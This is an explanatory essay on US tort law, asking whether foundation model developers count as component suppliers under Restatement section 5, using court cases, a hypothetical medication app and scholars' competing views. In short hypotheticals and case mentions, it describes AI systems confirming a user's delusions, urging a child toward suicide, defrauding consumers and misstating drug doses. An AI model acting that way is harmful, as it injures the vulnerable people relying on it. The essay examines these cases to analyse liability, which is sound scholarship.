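# Are foundation model developers component suppliers? The debate in tort scholarship

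## The component parts rule and how it would apply to an AI model

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many uses. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. The developer is the company that trains the model and makes it available. Some developers sell finished products themselves, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Often, though, another company, called an integrator, builds a product on a developer's model, such as a tutoring service or an app that answers questions about medicines. The user deals with the integrator and may never learn who developed the model.

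If the product injures that user, the integrator is the obvious company to sue. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, determines whether the developer must also pay. In the United States, judges have mostly made this law state by state. One rule that might apply is the component parts doctrine, which courts developed in cases about valves, furnaces and silicone. It protects the supplier of a non-defective part from liability for the finished product, unless the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into that product.

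### Routes to liability

An injured person can try to hold a company in the supply chain liable on three legal grounds. One is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show what the company did wrong and that this caused the harm. Assemblers have long owed a duty of reasonable care for the parts they buy. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), which appears in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, New York's highest court held Buick responsible for selling a car without doing simple tests on its parts, even though Buick had bought the wheels from a reputable maker.

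Products liability depends on the condition of the product. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court set out the three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, such as a soda bottle that explodes. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. Under California law, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning about a danger that the seller knew or could have known about. Liability for defects is generally strict, meaning that the claimant need not prove carelessness, although the court accepted that warning claims are based more on negligence than the others are.

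Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the textbook case. Anyone who carries on an activity that remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care is liable for the harm it causes. The component parts doctrine does little to help a defendant against such a claim, because the claim does not depend on a product defect.

### Section 5, element by element

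The usual statement of the doctrine is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, writes Restatements to summarize the law that courts have made, and a Restatement binds a court only where that court adopts it. Under section 5, a commercial supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

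- Subsection (a): the component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- Subsection (b): the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

Subsection (a) applies ordinary products liability to the component. Veen (2009), in *Products liability*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, describes a California appeal, *Gonzalez v. Autoliv* (2007), in which the supplier of airbag parts argued that the risk-benefit test did not apply to component makers. The court applied the test to the component anyway. The torts scholar Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, expected most cases to depend on whether the component was defective, because suppliers seldom help design the finished product.

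Official comment e to the section gives examples of substantial participation under subsection (b). A supplier participates substantially if it designs a component to perform specifically as part of the buyer's product, helps modify the product to accept the component, or plays a substantial role in choosing a suitable component. Building to the buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does giving technical advice about the component alone. *Component Suppliers* (Bowbeer, 2000), written by counsel at the manufacturer 3M and hardly neutral, bases the distinction on what the buyer asks for. Under that test, a supplier does not participate substantially by providing a part that meets a temperature range the buyer names, but it does if the buyer asks for help developing or choosing a part for a particular product.

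McArthur Davis's case shows that a claim that a supplier participated in integrating its component can reach a jury on little evidence. Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Sharp microwave-oven plant in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, and each had a light curtain on its front, a set of infrared beams that shut the line down when something broke them. A company called Orii drew the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put a robotic unloader permanently inside the last press's beams, so the line could run only with that curtain off. When Davis reached in to clear a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost half his thumb and three fingers. His own expert found nothing wrong with the press before it was integrated into the line, and the federal trial court ruled for Komatsu.

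The Sixth Circuit then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court what Tennessee law was. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee court adopted section 5 and comment e but did not apply them to the facts. The Sixth Circuit, in *Davis v. Komatsu American Industries Corp.* (2001), then reversed the ruling for Komatsu. Komatsu had wired its presses to take commands from Orii's controls, and the two companies had discussed the integration before installation. A jury could find that this was substantial participation, and that the integration had caused the injury by disabling the light curtain. The ruling did not establish that Komatsu was liable, since judges at that stage read the evidence in the injured person's favor. Still, it is in slight tension with comment e's exclusion of technical services, because a supplier whose engineers talk a customer through an integration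 could not count on an early dismissal.

California judges call the doctrine a defense, but the state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove the defect in the component or the supplier's participation. According to the instruction's notes, the doctrine does not protect the supplier if the supplied item never became part of a different product and itself caused the injury when used as intended.

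### Bulk suppliers and knowledgeable buyers

The doctrine also covers raw materials, on the reasoning that someone who sells a multi-use material in bulk cannot follow it into every product and may rely on knowledgeable buyers to warn and protect end users. The Restatement's drafters wrote in comment c that sand, gravel or kerosene cannot be defectively designed. California's test comes from *Artiglio v. General Electric Co.* (1998), a case about silicone in breast implants. Under that test, a supplier owes consumers no duty if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, manufacturing changes it substantially, and the supplier has only a limited role in the finished product. The silicone supplier was not liable, even though it knew its material would be used in implants.

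*Webb* concerned a material that could not pass that test. William Webb handled asbestos-cement pipe as a warehouseman and driver between 1969 and 1979, and in 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Johns-Manville because Johns-Manville knew as much about asbestos as any company in the country.

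The California Supreme Court recognized such a defense, called the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine, and required the supplier to prove it. The supplier must show that it either warned the buyer adequately or knew that the buyer was, or should have been, aware of the specific danger. It must also show that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people downstream. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could feasibly have warned users itself.

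Special Electric failed on nearly all of this. It had no evidence of actual reliance. The record did not show that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other asbestos, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that it was safer. The jury had put 18 percent of the fault on Special Electric and 49 percent on Johns-Manville, and the court found enough evidence to support the verdict. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but wanted a stricter rule, under which the supplier must either warn its buyer or know that the buyer is already aware of the danger. She also doubted that suppliers have no way to trace their materials after two decades of advances in information technology.

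### Why courts protect suppliers

Courts give many of the same reasons for the rule, and the Tennessee Supreme Court collected several of them. A supplier liable for every finished product would need to hire experts to check machines it had no part in developing. The assembler knows its own product and is already responsible for its safety, so a second inspection would add cost and discourage innovation for little gain. Fischer argues in economic terms that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can find and fix the danger at the least expense. His example is Teflon, which its manufacturer developed for industry and sold in very small amounts to makers of medical implants. A duty to research implants would have given the manufacturer a strong reason to refuse all medical sales, including useful ones.

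Fischer thought that section 5 needed to be supplemented, however, and drew on *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978). Ford had made a truck chassis that another company turned into a garbage truck. The truck, which had no back-up alarm, backed into a man. The court asked at which stage the trade usually installs such alarms, who knows most about the hazard, and at which stage installation is most practical. Ford was not liable, because its chassis had many uses and only some of them needed an alarm.

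The main objection to section 5 is that the assembler may be unable to pay. *The Buck Stops Here*, a *Florida Bar Journal* article in favor of the rule, concedes that an injured person may be left with a bankrupt manufacturer but replies that most products cases carry this risk. That reply is weaker if the typical assembler is a startup and its supplier is much richer. Critics also fear that suppliers will avoid learning how buyers use their parts. Bowbeer made the same complaint about the alternative, because holding a supplier liable for what it knows also gives it a reason to know little. The Florida article describes a partial remedy, in which courts may deny the rule's protection to a supplier that knows much more than the assembler about the danger of a particular use.

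### An invented example: the medication app

Suppose a small company uses a large developer's general model to build an app that answers questions about prescriptions. A patient asks how often to take methotrexate, which people with arthritis take once a week. The app says to take it daily. The patient follows the advice and dies. Assume for the moment that the court treats software as a product.

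In the simplest version, the integrator passes each question to the unaltered model and the model gets this one wrong. The developer gave no help with the app, so the case depends on whether the model was itself defective under subsection (a). One wrong answer is not enough to prove that it was. The patient's family would have to show that a safer design was possible without losing too much usefulness, perhaps a model that declines to state doses or checks them against a drug database. The developer would answer that it sold a general tool and that the integrator chose to use it for pharmacy advice.

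Two of the drafters' illustrations, which Fischer sets side by side, mark out the ground. The maker of a pool liner without depth markings is liable if the liner is defectively designed for all pools. A supplier of multi-use foam is not liable for failing to warn about its use in disposable dishware, even if it knows of the danger. A general model resembles the foam in its range of uses. Unlike sand or kerosene, though, it is something that people designed, and questions about medicines are an ordinary thing to ask it. (A Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in his care, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* relates, has sued the company that supplies the chatbot itself, so a dispute like his can reach the question of defect without any component rule.)

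The family can also claim a warning defect if the developer never warned integrators about dosing errors. Under *Webb*, the developer would then have to prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the integrator. If the app adds little to the model beyond a name and a screen, the family can also invoke the limit in California's jury instruction and argue that the model never became part of a different product.

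Suppose the developer supplied the model with a filter that blocks dosing answers and refers people to a pharmacist, and the integrator switched the filter off because customers complained. If the model was sound as supplied, the claim against the developer under subsection (a) fails. The claim under subsection (b) also fails because the developer did not participate in the integration, which leaves the integrator as the remaining defendant. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a similar New Jersey case that *The Buck Stops Here* recounts, a fabricator cut holes in a tank for safety devices, but nobody installed the devices when the tank went into a larger system. The fabricator was not liable. The family might reply that a filter so easy to remove is itself a design defect, or that the developer knew of the removal and understood the danger better than the integrator did. Davis's case also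 shows a risk for developers, because the Sixth Circuit left Komatsu's part in the integration for a jury to judge even though Orii had drawn the layout that kept the light curtain off.

If the developer's engineers helped to tune the app, the developer's liability depends first on whether that help counts as participation in the integration. Training the model further on the integrator's drug questions would count, because the engineers would be designing a component to perform specifically as part of that product, which is the first example in comment e. Explaining how to connect to the developer's servers would only be technical advice. The family must also show that the integration caused the fatal answer. The developer should not be liable under subsection (b) if its engineers worked on the speed of the replies, however many hours they put in, and an error in the integrator's own drug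 table changed the weekly dose to a daily one. Fischer would limit liability further. He discusses a Rhode Island case in which a distributor chose the parts for a conveyor that lacked a guard, and he doubts that the distributor should be liable if only the contractor on site could have made the guard.

### Is software a product?

Section 5 applies to components of products, and the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. Reed Smith's *Courts Redefining Software as Product Generates New Risks* explains that many courts have dismissed product liability claims over software because it isn't tangible and because customers usually license it rather than buy it.

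Courts disagree on whether software is a product, and *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) collects rulings on both sides. In 2023, one California court found Facebook more like a service than a product, and another held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. That same year, a federal court in California allowed product liability claims over particular platform functions that it could compare to tangible property. In Florida, a court treated Lyft's app as a product in 2022, and a federal court did the same for a chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). In the consolidated California suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review.

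Mark Geistfeld of New York University proposes that an AI output functions like a product when its safety rests on an implied representation that a court can check without examining the provider's conduct (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product*, 2026). Fiction carries no implied promise of truth, so a story-writing system provides a service. A stated dose is either right or wrong, so the medication app would probably count as a product. Legislators may classify AI systems as products before courts do. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was before an Assembly committee in November 2026.

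If a court decides the model is a service, the patient's family has to prove negligence, and section 5 does not strictly apply. The developer could still raise much the same argument, because California courts allow the component parts defense against negligence claims too.

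## The view that component law can govern foundation models

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, Beatriz Botero Arcila uses decades of court decisions about suppliers of raw materials and parts to work out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. She divides the life of an AI system into at least three stages: programming, fine-tuning and implementation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. A different company may carry out each stage, and others may sell them inputs such as pre-labeled data.

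She takes five factors from the supplier cases for courts to consider: the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which precautions are most efficient, the context in which the system is deployed, whether suppliers should foresee specific uses and risks, and how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

### The five factors and the medication app

In the medication app, each company has part of the relevant expertise. The developer knows how it trained the model and how often the model gets facts wrong. The integrator chose to advise people about prescriptions, so it ought to know that patients take some drugs weekly, or hire someone who knows. A startup without a pharmacist may know little about either the model or the drugs, which is a reason to expect more of the developer, at least if the developer knew who its customer was.

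The most efficient stage for a precaution depends on the precaution. The developer could train the model to refuse every question about doses, which would protect the users of every app but make the model much less useful to hospitals and pharmacists. The integrator could instead check each dose against a drug database, for its own app alone. The court in *Verge* reasoned in this way when it excused Ford from putting a back-up alarm on every chassis. Some precautions are still more efficient when the developer takes them. If the model confuses weekly and daily schedules for many drugs, correcting it once in training takes less work than having a thousand integrators each find the fault.

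The context of deployment counts against the integrator, which gave the answers directly to patients without a pharmacist in between. Foreseeability counts somewhat against the developer. Even if the developer had never heard of this app, it could expect people to ask the model about medicines and some of the answers to be wrong.

Participation is broader here than in section 5 because it includes participation in the harmful outcome as well as in the integration. A developer that did not help with the app took no part in the integration, but the fatal sentence was still its model's unaltered output.

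Under the five factors, a court would probably divide the loss if the integrator simply passed questions to the model, put it on the integrator if the integrator had switched off a working filter, and shift much of it to the developer if the developer's engineers had tuned the model for the app. These results seem sensible but are harder to predict than results under section 5. A developer that stayed out of the integration can ask a judge to dismiss a claim under subsection (b) before trial, but it would have more trouble getting an early dismissal under five factors that point in different directions.

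In a 2025 report commissioned by Mozilla, Botero Arcila applies a related framework to European Union law, but she does not use supplier law to excuse developers. As a baseline, she proposes that the companies along the chain share responsibility where the claimant can show fault. She would ease or shift the burden of proof, give claimants better access to evidence, and in some cases apply a stricter regime such as product liability.

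In a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Liability Along Value Chain* (2025), she writes that an accident involving AI often follows from several mistakes, which are hard to identify because the technology is opaque. The evidence rules respond to this problem. The patient's family would not know at first whether the daily dose came from the model, the integrator's instructions to the model or a faulty drug table, and the companies hold the records that would show which.

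### Sharkey's case for the defective component

Catherine Sharkey, a torts scholar at New York University, argues more directly for holding developers liable. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she quotes the California Supreme Court's reasons for applying strict liability to component makers. These makers belong to the enterprise that makes and markets the product, may be the only member the injured person can reach, and may be best placed to make the product safe. A developer that disclaims responsibility for what others build on its model may therefore still be liable for supplying a defective component.

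This view applies subsection (a) of section 5 to a model, and it requires little new law once a court accepts that the model is a product. The claimant still has to prove the defect. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who doubts that products liability suits AI, quotes Sharkey in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as saying that a claimant could do this by citing the developer's choices, such as how it cleaned its training data or tested the model.

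Sharkey would place liability on the cheapest cost avoider, and Fischer used the same test to defend suppliers. They reach different results partly because Fischer was thinking of firms like the Teflon manufacturer, for which medical implants were a sideline, while Sharkey has in mind a company that mass-markets one system to the public and can test it before and after release. Neither description fits every case. The developer can most cheaply fix a model that misstates doses in general, but it has no cheap way to discover that one integrator's drug table is out of date.

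Sharkey also values lawsuits for the information they produce. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she compares AI with medicines. Regulators approve a drug based on clinical trials, but more risks appear once a larger and more varied population takes it, and the threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. She expects tort law to do the same for AI until regulators know enough to write good rules. Bowbeer's objection that such liability also rewards ignorance applies here.

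This view assumes that AI is a product. Sharkey thinks courts go wrong when they ask whether a thing is tangible. The Ninth Circuit rejected product liability claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers fell severely ill, although it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products. An AI system has since misidentified a mushroom, which put someone in the hospital, and Sharkey questions whether the form of the information should decide such a case.

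She would have courts ask instead whether the reasons for strict liability apply, an approach the Restatement allows when its definition of a product gives no clear answer. Those reasons include mass production, the difficulty of proving carelessness, deterrence and spreading losses. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba classes were not products because the operator did not market them to the general public. The Second Circuit treated navigation charts as products because the publisher mass-produced them without tailoring them to anyone. ChatGPT resembles the charts because every user starts from the same system. An AI agent fine-tuned on one law firm's work looks more like a service.

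This distinction could have an odd result in a supply chain. If a hospital ordered a version of the medication app only for its own patients, a court might call the app a service and the mass-marketed model inside it a product. The patient's family could then sue the developer over a defect, but to recover from the integrator they would have to prove that it was careless.

At least one court has applied component law to a model. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the judge in *Garcia* ruled that Google could be liable as a component part manufacturer, based on allegations that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the Character.AI app. Sharkey's argument goes further, because it would apply even to a developer that took no part in the integration.

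### *DeVries* and the asbestos analogy

Sharkey also argues that a manufacturer can be liable for a danger that someone else adds later. She relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries served on Navy ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended. The manufacturers delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, in "bare-metal" condition, and the Navy added the asbestos. Both men developed cancer and later died. Their families sued the equipment manufacturers for failing to warn, because the asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune from suit.

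The trial court ruled for the manufacturers because they had not supplied the asbestos. The appeals court revived the claims, holding that a manufacturer could be liable if it could foresee that someone would add asbestos. By six votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both approaches. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a foreseeability rule would make companies imagine every possible use of their products and would flood users with warnings. Under the rule the Court adopted, a manufacturer must warn when three conditions hold:

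- Its product requires the added part.
- It knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

The requirement is also met when the manufacturer directs the buyer to add the part, or when the product would be useless without it. The Court left the trial court to apply the new rule to the evidence, without finding the manufacturers liable.

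Sharkey compares an image generator to the turbine in *DeVries* and child sexual abuse material to the asbestos. If the developer learns that people are fine-tuning its generator on such material to make deepfakes of minors, it may have a duty to warn or to build safeguards. She reads *DeVries* to mean that a manufacturer can be liable for what others later do if it had reason to know that they would do it. That reading is close to the foreseeability rule the Court rejected.

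The analogy also fails to meet the Court's conditions. The Navy's turbines needed asbestos to work as intended, but an image generator does not need abusive images to work. A person who trains a model on such images knows what he is making, and warning him would not protect the children in them. Protecting them requires a model that resists this kind of training, but *DeVries* concerned only the duty to warn.

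The roles in *DeVries* do not match either. The defendants made the main product, and the asbestos was the component. The Court put the duty on them partly because the maker of the main product knows what the combined product will be, while a parts maker may know only that its part could be used in many different products. If a foundation model is a component, its developer is in the position of the parts maker, and the integrator is in a position like the defendants'. When an app adds only a name and a screen, the model could be considered the main product and its developer compared to the defendants. But that developer would no longer be a component supplier, so the case is of little help in deciding what component suppliers owe.

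State courts do not have to follow the ruling, because the Court limited it to maritime law, where courts have long shown special concern for sailors. *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, contrasts the ruling with comment b to section 5, under which a supplier generally has to warn only about its own product's risks. State law is divided. The highest courts of New York and Maryland had already adopted similar rules in asbestos cases, but in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to require manufacturers to warn about the dangers of products they do not design, make or sell.

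Part of Sharkey's argument survives these objections. *DeVries* gives some support to a claim against a developer that calls for the dangerous addition. Suppose a developer instructs integrators to connect its model to a particular drug database, knowing that the database confuses weekly and daily doses. A New York court could reasonably require a warning. Sharkey's view that developers must keep monitoring their models after release does not depend on *DeVries*, because section 10 of the same Restatement recognizes a duty to warn after sale about some substantial risks. In the image generator example, a model that loses its safeguards after a little fine-tuning may have a design defect, and the victims could make that claim under subsection (a).

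### A bill to make the developer the manufacturer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants state legislatures to settle the question by statute. In July 2026 it published a model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which would class the most capable general models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A claimant would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's existing law. Courts deciding this would also consider the developer's testing, its safety protocols and whether people could realistically have intervened to prevent the harm.

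If a defective model caused harm, every company in the chain whose conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause would be jointly and severally liable. The injured person could collect the full amount from any of them, and that company could seek contributions from the others. This would address the main objection to section 5, that the assembler may be unable to pay. The bill would also void any contract that makes an integrator cover the developer's liability.

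A developer could avoid manufacturer status only by proving a "substantial alteration". It would have to show that someone else materially changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risk profile, that it could not reasonably have foreseen this change at release or at the last update, and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering would not count, nor would any change that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable.

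Section 5 of the Restatement presumes that a component supplier is not liable, whereas the bill treats the developer as the manufacturer however little it had to do with the app. Foreseeability also matters more under the bill. A developer that could foresee a modification remains responsible for the modified model, while the Restatement's foam supplier need not warn about dishware made from its foam even if it knows of that use.

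Under section 5, the developer would probably win the case of the medication app whose filter the integrator switched off, but the bill could change that result. If the developer's own documentation explained how to turn the filter off, doing so would not count as a substantial alteration under the bill. The family would still need to prove a defect, but it could cite the bill's provision on whether safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention.

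The bill defines a deployer as anyone who integrates a covered model or makes one available, and it includes deployers among the companies that are jointly and severally liable. The startup behind the medication app could therefore owe the full amount, although it could seek contribution from the developer. This contradicts the institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which states that liability falls only on frontier developers and not on startups.

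Leyi Zhang's *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* suggests a different objection. Zhang argues that the law wrongly treats third-party fine-tuning as ordinary use. In Zhang's view, fine-tuning restructures the model's behavior and risks, so if the law ignores it, responsibility no longer matches actual control. The bill comes close to the approach Zhang criticizes because it still treats the developer as the manufacturer after routine fine-tuning. If an integrator's training data taught a sound model the wrong dose, the integrator would share liability under the bill, but the developer would still have to argue that the model was not defective when it left the developer's control.

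### The case for a shield

The best judicial argument for protecting developers is Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *DeVries*, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined. He argued that the company that makes a dangerous thing can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that making others share its duty weakens its incentive to act. He also feared that warnings about other companies' products would crowd out useful warnings, and asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. He and Justice Kavanaugh reached opposite conclusions, though each cited Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*, a founding work on cheapest cost avoiders.

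Applied to AI, the argument is that an integrator will test its app less carefully if it expects a rich developer to pay part of the damages. The developer would have to study pharmacy, tutoring and every other field its customers enter, or turn away customers in risky fields. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) add, in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, that the developer of a general model works at a distance from the eventual harm and may be unable to foresee many of the model's uses. Even when the developer can predict the field of use, it may not be able to predict a specific output. They observe that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organize by phone.

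The telephone comparison is weak for the medication app because a telephone transmits what the caller says, while the model generated the dose. Wang and colleagues themselves reject an exemption for developers, because developers keep access to the core of the system and can control what they release. They also doubt that the component parts doctrine works well for AI. The doctrine requires courts to separate the component from the finished product, but they argue that fine-tuning changes the model so thoroughly that nobody can cleanly divide the result into its original parts. Courts would have to reconstruct each modification, which would make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

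This difficulty arises only in some cases. An integrator that passes questions to an unaltered model has not changed the component. Even when the buyer does change it substantially, that change weighs in the supplier's favor under California's test for raw materials. A model can also be better evidence than silicone. If the developer has kept the original version, an expert can put the patient's question to it many times and compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned version.

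A full shield would protect even the developer of a defective model. Botero Arcila, Sharkey, and Wang and colleagues do not defend such a shield, and section 5 does not provide one. Gorsuch's dissent does not support one either. He noted that everyone agreed the companies that supplied the asbestos had to warn about its known dangers. When an unaltered model produces the wrong dose, the danger comes from the model itself, so its developer is closer to the asbestos supplier than to the manufacturer of a bare-metal turbine.

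## The view that other tort rules should govern

Section 5 addresses defective products, but plaintiffs can also sue developers on other grounds. Ketan Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would hold the developers of advanced AI strictly liable. Under either approach, a court could decide many cases without first settling whether a model is a product or a component.

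### The RAND primer on existing law

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), begins with the general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Developers already owe this duty, even without legislation on AI.

Courts give great weight to industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable. If most developers take a precaution, skipping it is strong evidence of negligence unless the developer did something comparably rigorous instead. The primer's examples of such precautions include testing models for dangerous capabilities and monitoring how customers use a model on the developer's servers. Careful developers can therefore raise the standard for their competitors by publishing new safety methods and persuading industry bodies to adopt them. Violating a safety statute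 can be even stronger evidence of negligence. In an article for Lawfare, Ramakrishnan and his co-authors explain that courts often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to cause harm, whether on purpose or by accident, if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. This finding matters most to a company whose customers build on its model, since it covers careless integrators as well as criminals. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some require the harm to have been especially easy to foresee. Claimants can point to developers' open discussion of misuse, while developers can respond that many of the risks are new and have never led to harm. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey would not be surprised if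 the states split on the question, as they have over guns.

The primer also has a chapter on products liability. RAND's list of its contents includes whether AI systems are products, the tests for design defects, and warnings. No heading concerns component suppliers, and the primer's key findings do not mention them.

### Harm from models that nobody sold

Ramakrishnan makes a fuller case for negligence in his 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He observes that products liability applies only to companies that sell or commercially distribute a product, whereas a developer can cause harm with a model it has not released. An employee might steal a poorly guarded model and use it to kill people. A developer might lend a copy to an outside tester without checking whether the tester can keep it safe. A developer might also use an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message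 boards, where the model confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother and the man attacks his brother. Negligence law can cover all of these cases, as well as a developer that publishes a model for no commercial reason.

Weil makes the same point about the limits of products liability. Some other law must therefore govern developers as well, but this is not an argument against section 5, because nobody in these examples has built a product on the model. In the medication app example, the developer supplied its model commercially, so products liability applies if the model is a product.

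### Faults of design and faults of testing

Ramakrishnan's other objection does apply to the medication app. Under California's standard instruction on the risk-benefit test, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. But an automated process of trial and error finds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so nobody designs them. A claimant may object only that the developer tested the model too little before releasing it. Asking jurors about "an alternative design" is then a confusing way to ask how much testing was enough. Under the negligence instruction, jurors would simply consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

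The mismatch is worse when the fault lies in monitoring. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious use of a model and employees review what it flags. If the employees were careless, redesigning the model would not have helped. If a second model reviews the flagged use instead, a products claim may depend on whether that model counts as a component of the product on sale. Ramakrishnan thinks calling it a component would be strained if it runs separately and only reads the first model's output. He sees no good reason for liability to depend on such details.

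Sharkey's point that a developer's choices can be evidence of a defect partly answers this objection. Ramakrishnan accepts her point but argues that the design question can still distort how much those choices matter. Adding a negligence claim may not fix this, because jurors hear both claims together and courts enforce the boundary between them. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that a jury that found no defect in a car's design could not also find that the company had designed it negligently.

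This is a prediction about how jurors will think, and it is stronger in some cases than in others. The usual instruction would serve the patient's family fairly well because they can easily describe a safer design, but it would serve them badly if their best evidence was that the developer had cut its testing short. Ramakrishnan does not consider the objection decisive and is open to a narrow form of strict products liability for egregious behavior by a model. Sharkey does not want products liability to cover everything. According to Ramakrishnan, she and Kenneth Abraham argue in a forthcoming article that negligence should govern some AI harms.

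### The behavioral malfunction doctrine

A drawback of negligence is that claimants must prove carelessness, which usually requires expensive experts and internal documents. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide. The family could probably find evidence of negligence eventually, but the cost and uncertainty would lower any settlement and might deter them from suing.

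He proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury may infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer can still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it did. Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") for accidents that do not normally happen without negligence.

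Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- The model violated society's clear expectations of safety.
- The model acted against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had.

Courts could also begin without a definition, as they did with the word "defect" in the early years of products liability.

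One objection is that claimants who can rely on the malfunction itself will have less reason to look for evidence of corporate wrongdoing, and the public will lose the warning that such evidence provides. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants will still look for it, because proof of bad conduct brings larger awards. For instance, the family of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, has alleged that the company rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of safety staff.

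Ramakrishnan would also extend the developer's duty of care to some financial and emotional harm, which negligence law seldom covers. Without that change, a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no negligence claim against its developer. The family in the medication app example does not need the extension, because the patient died and negligence law already covers physical harm.

### Weil's case for strict liability

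In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development with setting off dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of an earlier draft of his main article, identifies two weaknesses in current law: claimants must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances.

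Punitive damages are central to Weil's plan because ordinary compensation cannot deter the worst disasters. A developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk when something smaller goes wrong. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Suppose, hypothetically, that an accident does $10 million of damage, and that the same conduct carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $1 billion, a hundred times the actual damage. If the developer had to pay only for the accident, it would have little reason to worry about the larger risk.

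Some of Weil's proposals in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* need legislation. He discusses compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and a safety fund that would receive part of any punitive damages. He also wants lawmakers to announce the new rules before the first disaster, so that developers can take them into account.

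According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues in his latest work, a July 2026 manuscript titled *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, that courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. But some dangerous behavior emerges in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent. If no precaution would have helped, Weil concludes, the developer was not negligent, however dangerous the release.

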